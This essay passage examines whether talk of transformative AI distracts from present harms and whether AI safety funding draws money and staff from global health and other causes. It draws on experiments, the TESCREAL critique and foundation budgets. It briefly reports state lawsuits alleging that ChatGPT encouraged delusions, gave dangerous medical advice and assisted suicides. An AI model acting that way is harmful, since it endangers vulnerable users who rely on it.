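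A funder can also look for signs of relabelling. The number of labelled projects rises quickly, but the share of each project that addresses the new concern stays small, and the total budget hardly changes. Few projects measure the result that the label implies. Ritchie's *World Bank Climate Mitigation* found that the Bank's projects for reducing emissions rarely track emissions. A health funder that required 30% of its grants to be "AI-ready" should expect to reach that target within a year or two, largely by relabelling grants it would have made anyway. It would learn more by asking each applicant which option they rejected because of AI, much like the test for judging projects by their effect on the transition.

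Some of the work belongs with specialists. The Bank forecasts that ten projects will deliver about half of the emissions cuts expected from its current portfolio. Together they cost $2.1 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Bank labelled as spending on emissions in 2024. A team dedicated to cutting emissions would presumably look for more projects like those ten. Kenny wants separate capital for climate, and Thomas thinks the case for a dedicated green bank gets stronger if the World Bank loses interest. But specialist funds don't guarantee good value. Kenny cites evidence that the cost of each tonne saved varies enormously in dedicated climate funds too.

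A specialist body has the advantage when a few projects produce most of the results and the necessary skills are rare, as in alignment research and tests of whether models help people make weapons. Working out how Malawi should pay its nurses if its tax revenue falls requires people who know Malawi's budget. For work like that, the gender evaluations suggest a small expert unit with its own money, and a named manager in each department who has to use the unit.

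### Where the comparisons fail

Institutions responded slowly in both cases. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. The OECD introduced its marker for climate adaptation in 2009 and published the first data in 2012, but the audit by Weikmans and colleagues that found the marker unreliable did not appear until 2017. On the same schedule, a funder that introduced an unreliable AI label in 2027 would not discover the problem until 2035. The transition might be over by then, so funders would have to check their labels within months and accept rougher evidence.

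Unlike nuclear weapons and climate change, AI can do some of the work of responding to the changes it causes. Borst and colleagues scored their 46,280 projects with a language model that is tiny by current standards. Today's models could read every project file in full, suggest how a plan might fail if AI advances quickly, and draft an alternative. A charity with five staff could get advice that once required a specialist unit.

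That would make screening much less work, but it wouldn't make anyone act on the results. Kenyan clinical officers ignored nearly a quarter of the red alerts from their AI tool, and aid officials with a budget to spend before the end of the year could easily do the same. Applicants can also use AI to write a convincing paragraph on AI readiness for any project. And a model can't find facts that nobody recorded. Missing information was the main weakness of the climate audits.

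Preparation for AI would also be harder to measure. People can count tonnes of carbon dioxide however a project is labelled, and Kenny used that count to show that ten projects accounted for about half of the expected cuts. Nobody has a comparable unit for how well a country has prepared for AI. Until someone develops one, a funder could have experts review the full documents for a small sample of grants, as CARE did. Its review of 117 projects was enough to lower an estimate covering more than 46,000 projects by over half.

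## Does talk of transformative AI draw attention away from present problems?

Critics of the AI industry have argued since 2023 that warnings about superintelligence draw the attention of voters, editors and legislators away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased software, surveillance and bad working conditions. A problem can lose this attention well before it loses any funding.

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that COVID, the war in Ukraine and climate change clearly were urgent. In June, a Nature editorial told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks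 today". Price and Connelly (2023) quote and dispute this line in *Nature and the Machines*.

### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres published the most ambitious version of this argument in 2024, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace all seven to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. They think the seven share a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom, and that billionaires who hold this belief have spent tens of billions of dollars promoting it.

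They also argue that companies pursuing AGI build systems meant to do anything, and that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use. In their view, the resulting errors and the environmental damage from such large models mostly harm people who are already badly off, while the companies describe themselves as guardians of humanity's future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes this as using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

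Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. Torres, quoted by DAIR, answers that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be so, but they disagree about what to do now, which matters more for policy. The history also isn't evidence about whether AI will speed up research or put people out of work. The complaint that talk of transformative AI draws attention away from present problems doesn't depend on the history, though, and many critics make it without mentioning eugenics.

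The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, is one of them. By its own account, Kate Brennan, a senior director there, used a New York Times discussion in October 2026 to move the conversation from abstract risk to harms that AI companies cause now. In November the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told WIRED that real safety concerns differ from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She pointed out that engineers already have rigorous methods for assessing risk.

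The critics make a factual claim about attention, a claim about who profits, and a moral claim about whose suffering counts. Researchers have tested part of the claim about attention.

### Do extinction headlines make people care less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its current harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

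Participants then rated extinction-type risks and present harms. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines did make people take extinction more seriously. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increase for present harms was smaller and could have been chance. People consistently thought present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were more likely than a catastrophe.

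One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The unweighted average of the two effects is about 0.15 points lower, which is too small to matter much even if it's real.

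Hoes was evidently not trying to defend talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes, in a somewhat irritated tone, that she called such talk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

The experiments leave out most of what worries the critics. Participants saw five headlines on one afternoon, which is very different from three years of coverage. They could also rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas editors, legislatures and foundations have to divide limited space, time and money between such issues. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes makes a more careful claim than the paper's title, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

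The experiments also concern harms from AI itself, so they provide little evidence about whether AI is pushing malaria or factory farming out of the news. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important they thought other social issues were, but don't report the answers in their short article.

Warnings about extinction may not hold people's attention very well. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that such warnings haven't led to sustained public action. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the surge of interest in AI risk in autumn 2026, so their claim about extinction warnings may be out of date. If their finding about concern holds, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

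### Editors and legislators

Attention to one subject need not reduce attention to another if total attention grows. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a month, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After a public scare it runs 30, half on each. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number has risen from eight to 15. If the paper had still run only ten stories, split evenly, the number about present harms would have fallen to five.

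Studies that measure only each topic's share of attention can't show whether talk of transformative AI draws attention away from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That supports the critics' description of the coverage, but it doesn't show which stories editors would have run instead. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings of spring 2023, but interest in AI was rising generally at the time.

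More recently, AI Now's press page lists 18 appearances and mentions between 8 October and 10 November 2026, including two in the New York Times and others in WIRED, on NPR and on C-SPAN. The institute chooses what to list, so this isn't a fair sample of the news. But it shows that journalists were still seeking out the critics in weeks when extinction was a leading topic. Some did so because of the safety debate. The Times asked what the rules for AI companies should be, and Kate Brennan said that the usual answers were too abstract.

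Legislators' time is harder to expand than space on a website, so talk of future risks could more easily displace present problems there. The early evidence from governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that month that hypothetical harms were taking up legislators' attention, called it quite comprehensive. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables about risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing present harms. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed its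 protections against both present harms and catastrophic risks.

The events of 2026 are a better check, because the extinction debate was much more prominent. In September the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and "doomerism", as Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls it, was going mainstream. On 14 October, eight American states sued OpenAI. The states allege, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicides. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. In December the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, as the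 European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a much wider moratorium on data centres.

These cases rule out the strongest version of the displacement claim, that extinction talk leaves no room for anything else, but they can't show how many more laws would have passed without it. European legislators had finished the nudification ban by July, before the debate peaked, and attorneys general enforce existing laws, so they don't have to compete for a legislature's time.

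The amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, until December 2027 and August 2028. This was a loss for the critics, because those duties address the harms they care about. But the Commission's main arguments for the delay were that technical standards weren't ready and that companies wanted lighter burdens. Commercial pressure therefore seems a much more likely explanation for the delay than fear of extinction.

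### Do the two sides want the same laws?

Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. For instance, a developer that has to pay for the damage its chatbot does has a reason to test its next model more carefully, whatever the danger turns out to be. Many funders of work on democracy already support audits and disclosure rules for similar reasons.

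Three responses from the American left on 14 September 2026 show how much people with similar politics can differ on this question. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, thought that nobody should trust what the executives say but that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict rules to hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and to prevent future harm. She has hardly switched sides, since her organisation has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare.

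Critics can answer that the remedies overlap less than they seem to. An audit that checks whether a model would help someone make a pathogen won't show that a benefits office's software wrongly rejects disabled applicants. If a government pays for that audit and assumes it has done enough, the applicants are no better off.

A more serious worry is that companies will offer promises about future models in exchange for leniency about present ones. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) describes Trump signing voluntary safety standards with the heads of several AI companies at the White House on 29 September 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru responded that the companies want to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. Such a bargain would harm people even if voters stayed just as worried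 about present harms, and no survey of the public would detect it. The eight states sued OpenAI fifteen days after the ceremony, so the agreement hasn't given the companies that protection so far. A federal law that overrode state liability in return for safety testing would be much stronger evidence for Gebru's view.

### Who profits from the warnings?

The claim that extinction talk serves AI companies rests on three arguments. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors and defence contracts. Rules written for very dangerous technology may be too expensive for all but the largest firms to follow, an outcome economists call regulatory capture. And a company that presents itself as the responsible one can argue that it should stay in charge. Gebru makes this last point in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026). She hears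 a message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

Executives do have these incentives, so their warnings aren't disinterested. But Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes too far in calling extinction a story imposed by the industry. The companies adopted an idea that was already in circulation, and some of their founders started them because of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book of such warnings in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Gebru remembers asking Elon Musk in 2015 why AI worried him more than climate change, and he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every human.

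The theory is also hard to test in the form Gebru gives it. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic amplified their warnings because they planned to sell shares to the public, and then used the same warnings as an excuse not to. Anthropic went public two weeks after the interview appeared. If the theory explains both a share sale and the lack of one, neither is evidence for it.

Having a motive to give a warning doesn't make the warning false. Companies that sell flood insurance benefit from talk of floods, but people who live by rivers should still find out their risk, preferably from a hydrologist rather than a salesman. Similarly, people assessing warnings about AI should give more weight to academics, outside evaluators and people who have resigned from AI companies than to the companies' executives. Some people in these groups are as worried as the executives.

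*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued in 2023 that if the executives believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. The usual reply is that less careful rivals would carry on. That may be sincere, but an executive who simply wanted to keep building would say the same. Models can now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023, so it is harder to say that nobody really expects dangerous systems soon. This weakens the claim that the risk is remote and, if anything, strengthens the charge of hypocrisy.

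### Whose suffering counts?

Some critics would object to talk of transformative AI even if it drew no attention away from present problems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* describes a focus on long-term, imagined risks as a disservice to the people AI is affecting today. This claim is about respect and priority, so counting headlines or laws can't confirm or refute it.

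Critics dislike reasoning that makes present harms look negligible next to a small chance of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to the Nature editorial, defends the standard risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose software wrongly ends disability payments for 10,000 people this year, and there is also a 0.1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The second risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which makes the 10,000 people seem negligible by comparison, and even more so if every future generation is counted.

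The principle is a good reason not to ignore the second risk, but it doesn't show that the first is small. The people who lost their payments have a claim against the office that wronged them, and that claim is no weaker because something worse might happen to everybody. A judge wouldn't dismiss a case about unpaid wages because war was likely. A government can reasonably use expected deaths to decide how much to spend on preventing each disaster, but they are a poor way to decide whether it owes someone an apology and her money back.

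The critics' case is strongest against people who weigh present lives against trillions of possible future ones. By that measure, no injustice today could ever be large enough to take priority, and it isn't surprising that people who suffer one find this insulting. But someone can fear extinction without counting future people at all, because it would also kill the 10,000 claimants and their children.

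This reply doesn't address Gebru and Torres's further complaint that the race to AGI takes resources from marginalised people now for the sake of a utopia promised to someone else. Forecasts of abundance don't answer it, because the workers who label disturbing images and the families who live beside a new data centre have no assurance of a share. The complaint applies mainly to the companies building AGI, and much less to a health ministry planning for its arrival. It would still stand if the forecasts came true, since a company that had created enormous wealth could better afford to pay the people it had harmed along the way.

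## Has AI drawn money and people away from other causes?

People who say that AI takes money from other causes can mean three different things:

1. Other causes receive less in total than they used to.
2. They receive a smaller share of what donors give.
3. They receive less than they would have received otherwise.

Suppose a foundation gives $80 million to health and $20 million to AI one year, and $120 million to each the next. Health has gained $40 million, but its share has fallen from 80% to 50%. Whether health received less than it would have without AI depends on why the budget grew. If all the extra money came from a new donor who was worried about AI, health is better off because of AI. If the foundation had planned to give health $200 million but moved some of that money to AI, health has lost $80 million. Only the second case is crowding out in the strict sense, and the foundation's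 accounts would not distinguish it from the first.

### Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving is a useful case because it funds AI safety, biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare largely with money from one donor. That donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The figures for AI and biosecurity below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

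| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's recommendations | | | $175 million at first, then $1 billion |

Coefficient Giving gave more to causes other than AI and biosecurity in 2025 than in 2024, but those causes received a smaller share of its total. Its giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. If the increase was exactly 50% and the 2025 total exactly $1 billion, it gave about $667 million in 2024. AI and biosecurity received $198 million in 2024 and $416 million in 2025, so funding for all other causes rose by roughly a quarter, from about $470 million to about $580 million, while their share fell from about 70% to 58%.

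In 2026 global health caught up with AI in Coefficient Giving's funding. According to GiveWell (2025), the original $175 million would have been a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's budget for the year, which implies a planned total of about $1.6 billion. AI, biosecurity and GiveWell's recommendations now total at least $2.15 billion. If the other programmes cost $600 million, GiveWell's recommendations would get about 36% of the total, the same as AI.

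Programmes outside AI, biosecurity and GiveWell's recommendations, such as farm animal welfare and housing reform, are the most likely to have lost share. If GiveWell's recommendations also got about $175 million in 2025, these other programmes had about 40% of that year's budget and would need around $1.4 billion in 2026 to keep that share. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare this year, but an increase on that scale seems unlikely.

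### Why GiveWell got $1 billion

Coefficient Giving announced the larger allocation in July 2026 and lowered its funding bar for global health from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. A funding bar is the minimum good per dollar that a funder requires of a grant. On this scale, 1x is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so each dollar of a grant at 1,000x does as much good as giving that person $1,000. A year of healthy life counts as $100,000, so a grant that saves one for every $100 spent scores 1,000x.

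Halving the bar returned it to its 2022–23 level. Coefficient Giving had raised it to about 2,100x in 2023, partly because its assets had declined. In December 2025 it lowered the bar only to 2,000x, although Good Ventures' assets had grown by roughly half in two years. The least effective grant Coefficient Giving will now make does half as much good per dollar as before. A funder with more money can go further down the list of good opportunities, so a lower bar isn't a sign of lower standards.

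GiveWell uses a different scale, multiples of its own benchmark, and lowered its bar from 8x to 6x earlier in 2026. It estimates that this may lead to about $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made this year. Coefficient Giving's 1,000x is roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, so a dollar moved from Coefficient Giving's weakest global health grant to GiveWell's weakest does about a third more good. Coefficient Giving gave this as its first reason for choosing GiveWell. Bed nets and vaccines are also easier to buy in bulk than scientific research or advocacy, which make up more of Coefficient Giving's own health portfolio.

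Coefficient Giving chose to spend more mainly because it expects much more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and from others. Suppose that each year the first $1 billion can go to programmes worth 6x and the second $1 billion only to programmes worth 4x. A funder who spends nothing this year and $2 billion next year averages 5x, while one who spends $1 billion in each year averages 6x. If other donors are going to arrive next year, a funder with cash today should therefore spend more of it now. Charities also need time to hire people and open offices before they can use larger sums well.

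The expected money may never arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes it as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health. If each were half what Coefficient Giving expects, only an eighth of the money would appear. It calls the $1 billion a one-off surge and a bet that other donors will take over. A charity that doubles its staff because of this money might have to lay off the new employees two years later.

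AI itself was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving expects safe transformative AI to reduce the need for health and development aid, so it wants to spend a fixed sum sooner. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year above inflation. After ten years it could buy 1.63 times as many bed nets. But if there is a 40% chance that nobody will need the nets by then, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.6 × 1.63, or 0.98 times the benefit of spending today, so waiting is slightly worse. If the chance is 20%, the expected benefit is 1.3 times as large, so waiting is better. Coefficient Giving's chief executive and its head of global health disagree about when transformative AI will come, but they didn't need to agree on that to make this decision. Good Ventures had also wanted to spend faster for a long time.

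Part of the money has already gone to malaria. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant so far, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, including $64 million from GiveWell. It will buy about 90 million bed nets for families in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to receive between 2027 and 2029. Ten of the country's 26 provinces had no funding for those years. GiveWell estimates that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, which works out to roughly $4,100 per death.

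### Would the $1 billion do more elsewhere?

Some effective altruists complained of the opposite, that global health was crowding out AI safety and other causes. They argued that over ten years, $1 billion would do more good in AI safety, biosecurity or the defence of American democracy than in global health.

They may be right about the value of the work, but it isn't clear that GiveWell's allocation took anything from it. Coefficient Giving is increasing its budgets for all these areas except possibly democracy, and says it is limited mainly by staff time. Its AI team has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The team recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A team already approving grants this fast probably couldn't have spent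 another $825 million well in the same year. It could have saved the money, though, so the objection has more force for someone who thinks the best opportunities in AI safety are still a few years away.

Another worry is that GiveWell now depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. GiveWell expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, and Coefficient Giving is providing roughly that amount. But GiveWell's other donors haven't left. Its *Metrics Report 2025* records that it raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than the year before, and that returning donors gave 77% more.

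### What would have happened without AI?

The answer depends on what "without AI" means. If the AI boom had never happened, Coefficient Giving would probably have had less money for everything. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient Giving doesn't name the volatile assets behind its forecast, but shares in AI companies are the obvious candidates. On this comparison, AI has probably increased the money available for other causes, including bed nets for Congolese children.

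But suppose the boom had happened and nobody at Coefficient Giving had worried about where AI was heading. The $1 billion for AI safety would have been free for other uses. At the Congo grant's cost per death prevented, it would have prevented about 240,000 deaths. The real number would be lower, because the cheapest opportunities would run out and some of the money would have gone unspent. Still, other causes almost certainly receive less than they would from a funder with the same wealth and no concern about AI.

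That is a real loss, and the growth of the health budget doesn't cancel it. Whether it was justified depends on how much good the AI grants do. People disagree about that, as they do over the resources claim, because there is no established figure for how many deaths a grant for alignment research prevents.

### The new AI fortunes

Far more money may be coming. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that stockholders must still approve the plan, and that the board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline.

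Employees have made pledges too. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic offered to give three shares for every one that early staff donated. Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will go to the public benefit, counting the founders' pledges and the new fund.

Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has given away just over $8 billion since 2014. The estimate is rough, and the intended giving may be delayed or never happen. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the historian Benjamin Soskis notes that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

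Charities have begun to prepare for donations from AI wealth. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects a fair amount of new support for animal advocacy. If he is right, AI wealth could bring animal charities more than they have lost to AI safety, since their budgets are small. One Anthropic employee with $10 million to give could change the plans of most organisations in that field.

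Much less money has arrived so far. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay fellows to work at nonprofits and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, or $4 million in all, along with free use of Claude.

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has started to spend more. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year as an early part of a $25 billion commitment, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The $1 billion is less than 1% of the value of its stake, and some effective altruists called it far too little.

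Most of what the OpenAI Foundation has announced has some connection with AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific data. Mahajan and Trefethen expect many medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as better models. One project will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore how AI can help with services such as housing advice, the arts and local news. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the oldest in America, has joined the OpenAI Foundation in a $50 million programme to improve city services with AI.

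This money need not have come out of grants to other causes, so they need not have lost funding overall. But it could still change what they do. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, warns in eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that nonprofits tend to reshape their programmes to fit the available funding, and that other causes can be neglected as a result. A housing charity that assigns its two best caseworkers to a chatbot because a donor will pay for that has fewer people to stop evictions, even though its income has gone up. The OpenAI Foundation has partly guarded against this by letting the 163 nonprofits spend their grants as they choose and use any AI tool or none.

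### Donors who profit from AI

Other critics object to where the money comes from. Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, calls such pledges "moral laundering". In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) points out that Anthropic's share prospectus contains more than 90 pages of warnings about the company's technology, including existential risk. She argues that a promise to give away billions doesn't excuse taking such risks to earn them. She adds that development economists were running randomised trials of health programmes years before effective altruism existed.

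The philosopher Kathleen Stock thinks that people who judge actions by their total benefit can easily persuade themselves that what is good for them is good for everyone else. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, Stock (2026) retells a former employee's story of being asked in an Anthropic job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job offer depended on his answer.

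Scharpf is right that a gift can't make a reckless act safe. If building a model risks catastrophe, the people exposed to that risk never agreed to accept it in return for bed nets. But this objection applies to Anthropic's decision to build the model, not to a malaria charity's decision to take the money once the model exists, because a net protects a child equally well whoever paid for it.

Charities do have reason to worry about depending on AI money. Donors with fortunes in AI shares lose money if governments restrict AI companies, so a group that relies on them may hesitate to call for restrictions. A group campaigning against Anthropic's data centres would also be unwise to count on a grant from the company's fund. Anthropic says that it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and that the fund will report on its activities. But the fund is a company that Anthropic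 wholly owns, so unlike a charitable foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. Wolfolds calls this voluntary transparency, with the decisions left to the company.

### Cuts in government aid

Global health has lost far more money to government aid cuts than to AI safety. Rich countries gave a little over $200 billion in official aid in 2024, and in 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID. A 10% cut from the 2024 level would remove about $20 billion a year. That is about 20 times what Coefficient Giving has allocated to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, or what it will spend on AI safety. GiveWell has made about $50 million in grants so far this year to fill urgent gaps that the cuts left in HIV treatment, malaria prevention and family planning.

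AI doesn't explain the cuts in foreign aid. The American government said that much foreign aid didn't serve the national interest, and Britain reduced its aid to pay for defence. Coefficient Giving didn't list the cuts among its reasons for the July decision, though some readers assumed that the cuts had prompted it.

The new fortunes probably wouldn't make up the difference either. If the whole $37 billion a year materialised and a tenth of it went to global health, global health would get $3.7 billion, less than a fifth of what a 10% cut in aid would remove. Someone who wants more money for clinics in poor countries would gain more by persuading one finance minister than by winning over every AI safety donor.

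### Staff and students

People are harder to divide between causes than money. A foundation whose assets double can give more to both malaria prevention and AI, but an economist who takes a job in AI policy can't also run a vaccine trial.

The number of people working on other causes doesn't seem to have fallen, at least where money is plentiful. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years and is still hiring. Some recruits to AI safety also come from fields that were unlikely to supply aid workers. Coefficient Giving has approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is also looking for people who would leave AI companies to found safety organisations, which would take staff from those companies rather than from malaria charities.

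Career advice and student groups could matter more in the long run, because they reach people before they have chosen a field. Since 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI in 2025, students who go there will find little new material on anything else. By then, AI safety groups were also recruiting quickly on many campuses. Other causes lose nobody if a computer science student who joins one would otherwise have worked at a bank, but a public health student who joins might otherwise have spent a career on tuberculosis. Membership figures don't show what members would otherwise have done, but groups could ask people when they join.

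Higher pay also draws people towards AI work. MacAskill estimates that a newcomer to technical AI safety could earn about $1 million a year, including shares. No animal charity can offer close to that. Coefficient Giving is now encouraging the AI safety groups it funds to raise salaries to compete for the best people. Few hen welfare campaigners could get a job as a machine-learning researcher, but fundraisers, managers and lawyers can move between causes easily. A small charity may take a year to replace a good one.

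Someone who leaves a malaria charity for a high salary can donate part of it back. At $4,100 for each death prevented, a person who earned $1 million a year and gave away half would pay for enough bed nets to prevent about 120 deaths a year. Very few people at any malaria charity prevent that many through their own work. The case for leaving is weaker for someone the charity couldn't replace at any salary, such as a manager whom the Congolese health ministry trusts.

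Such people seem to be scarce everywhere. In September, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals for new global health funds, each run by one general manager with the authority to solve a particular problem. It offers up to $10 million over two years just to develop the idea and find a leader, because it expects a shortage of good plans and people to carry them out. Its AI team also wants experienced people who can set strategy and build new programmes. Many candidates for one of these jobs would be good at the other, so hiring them for one cause makes them unavailable to the other.
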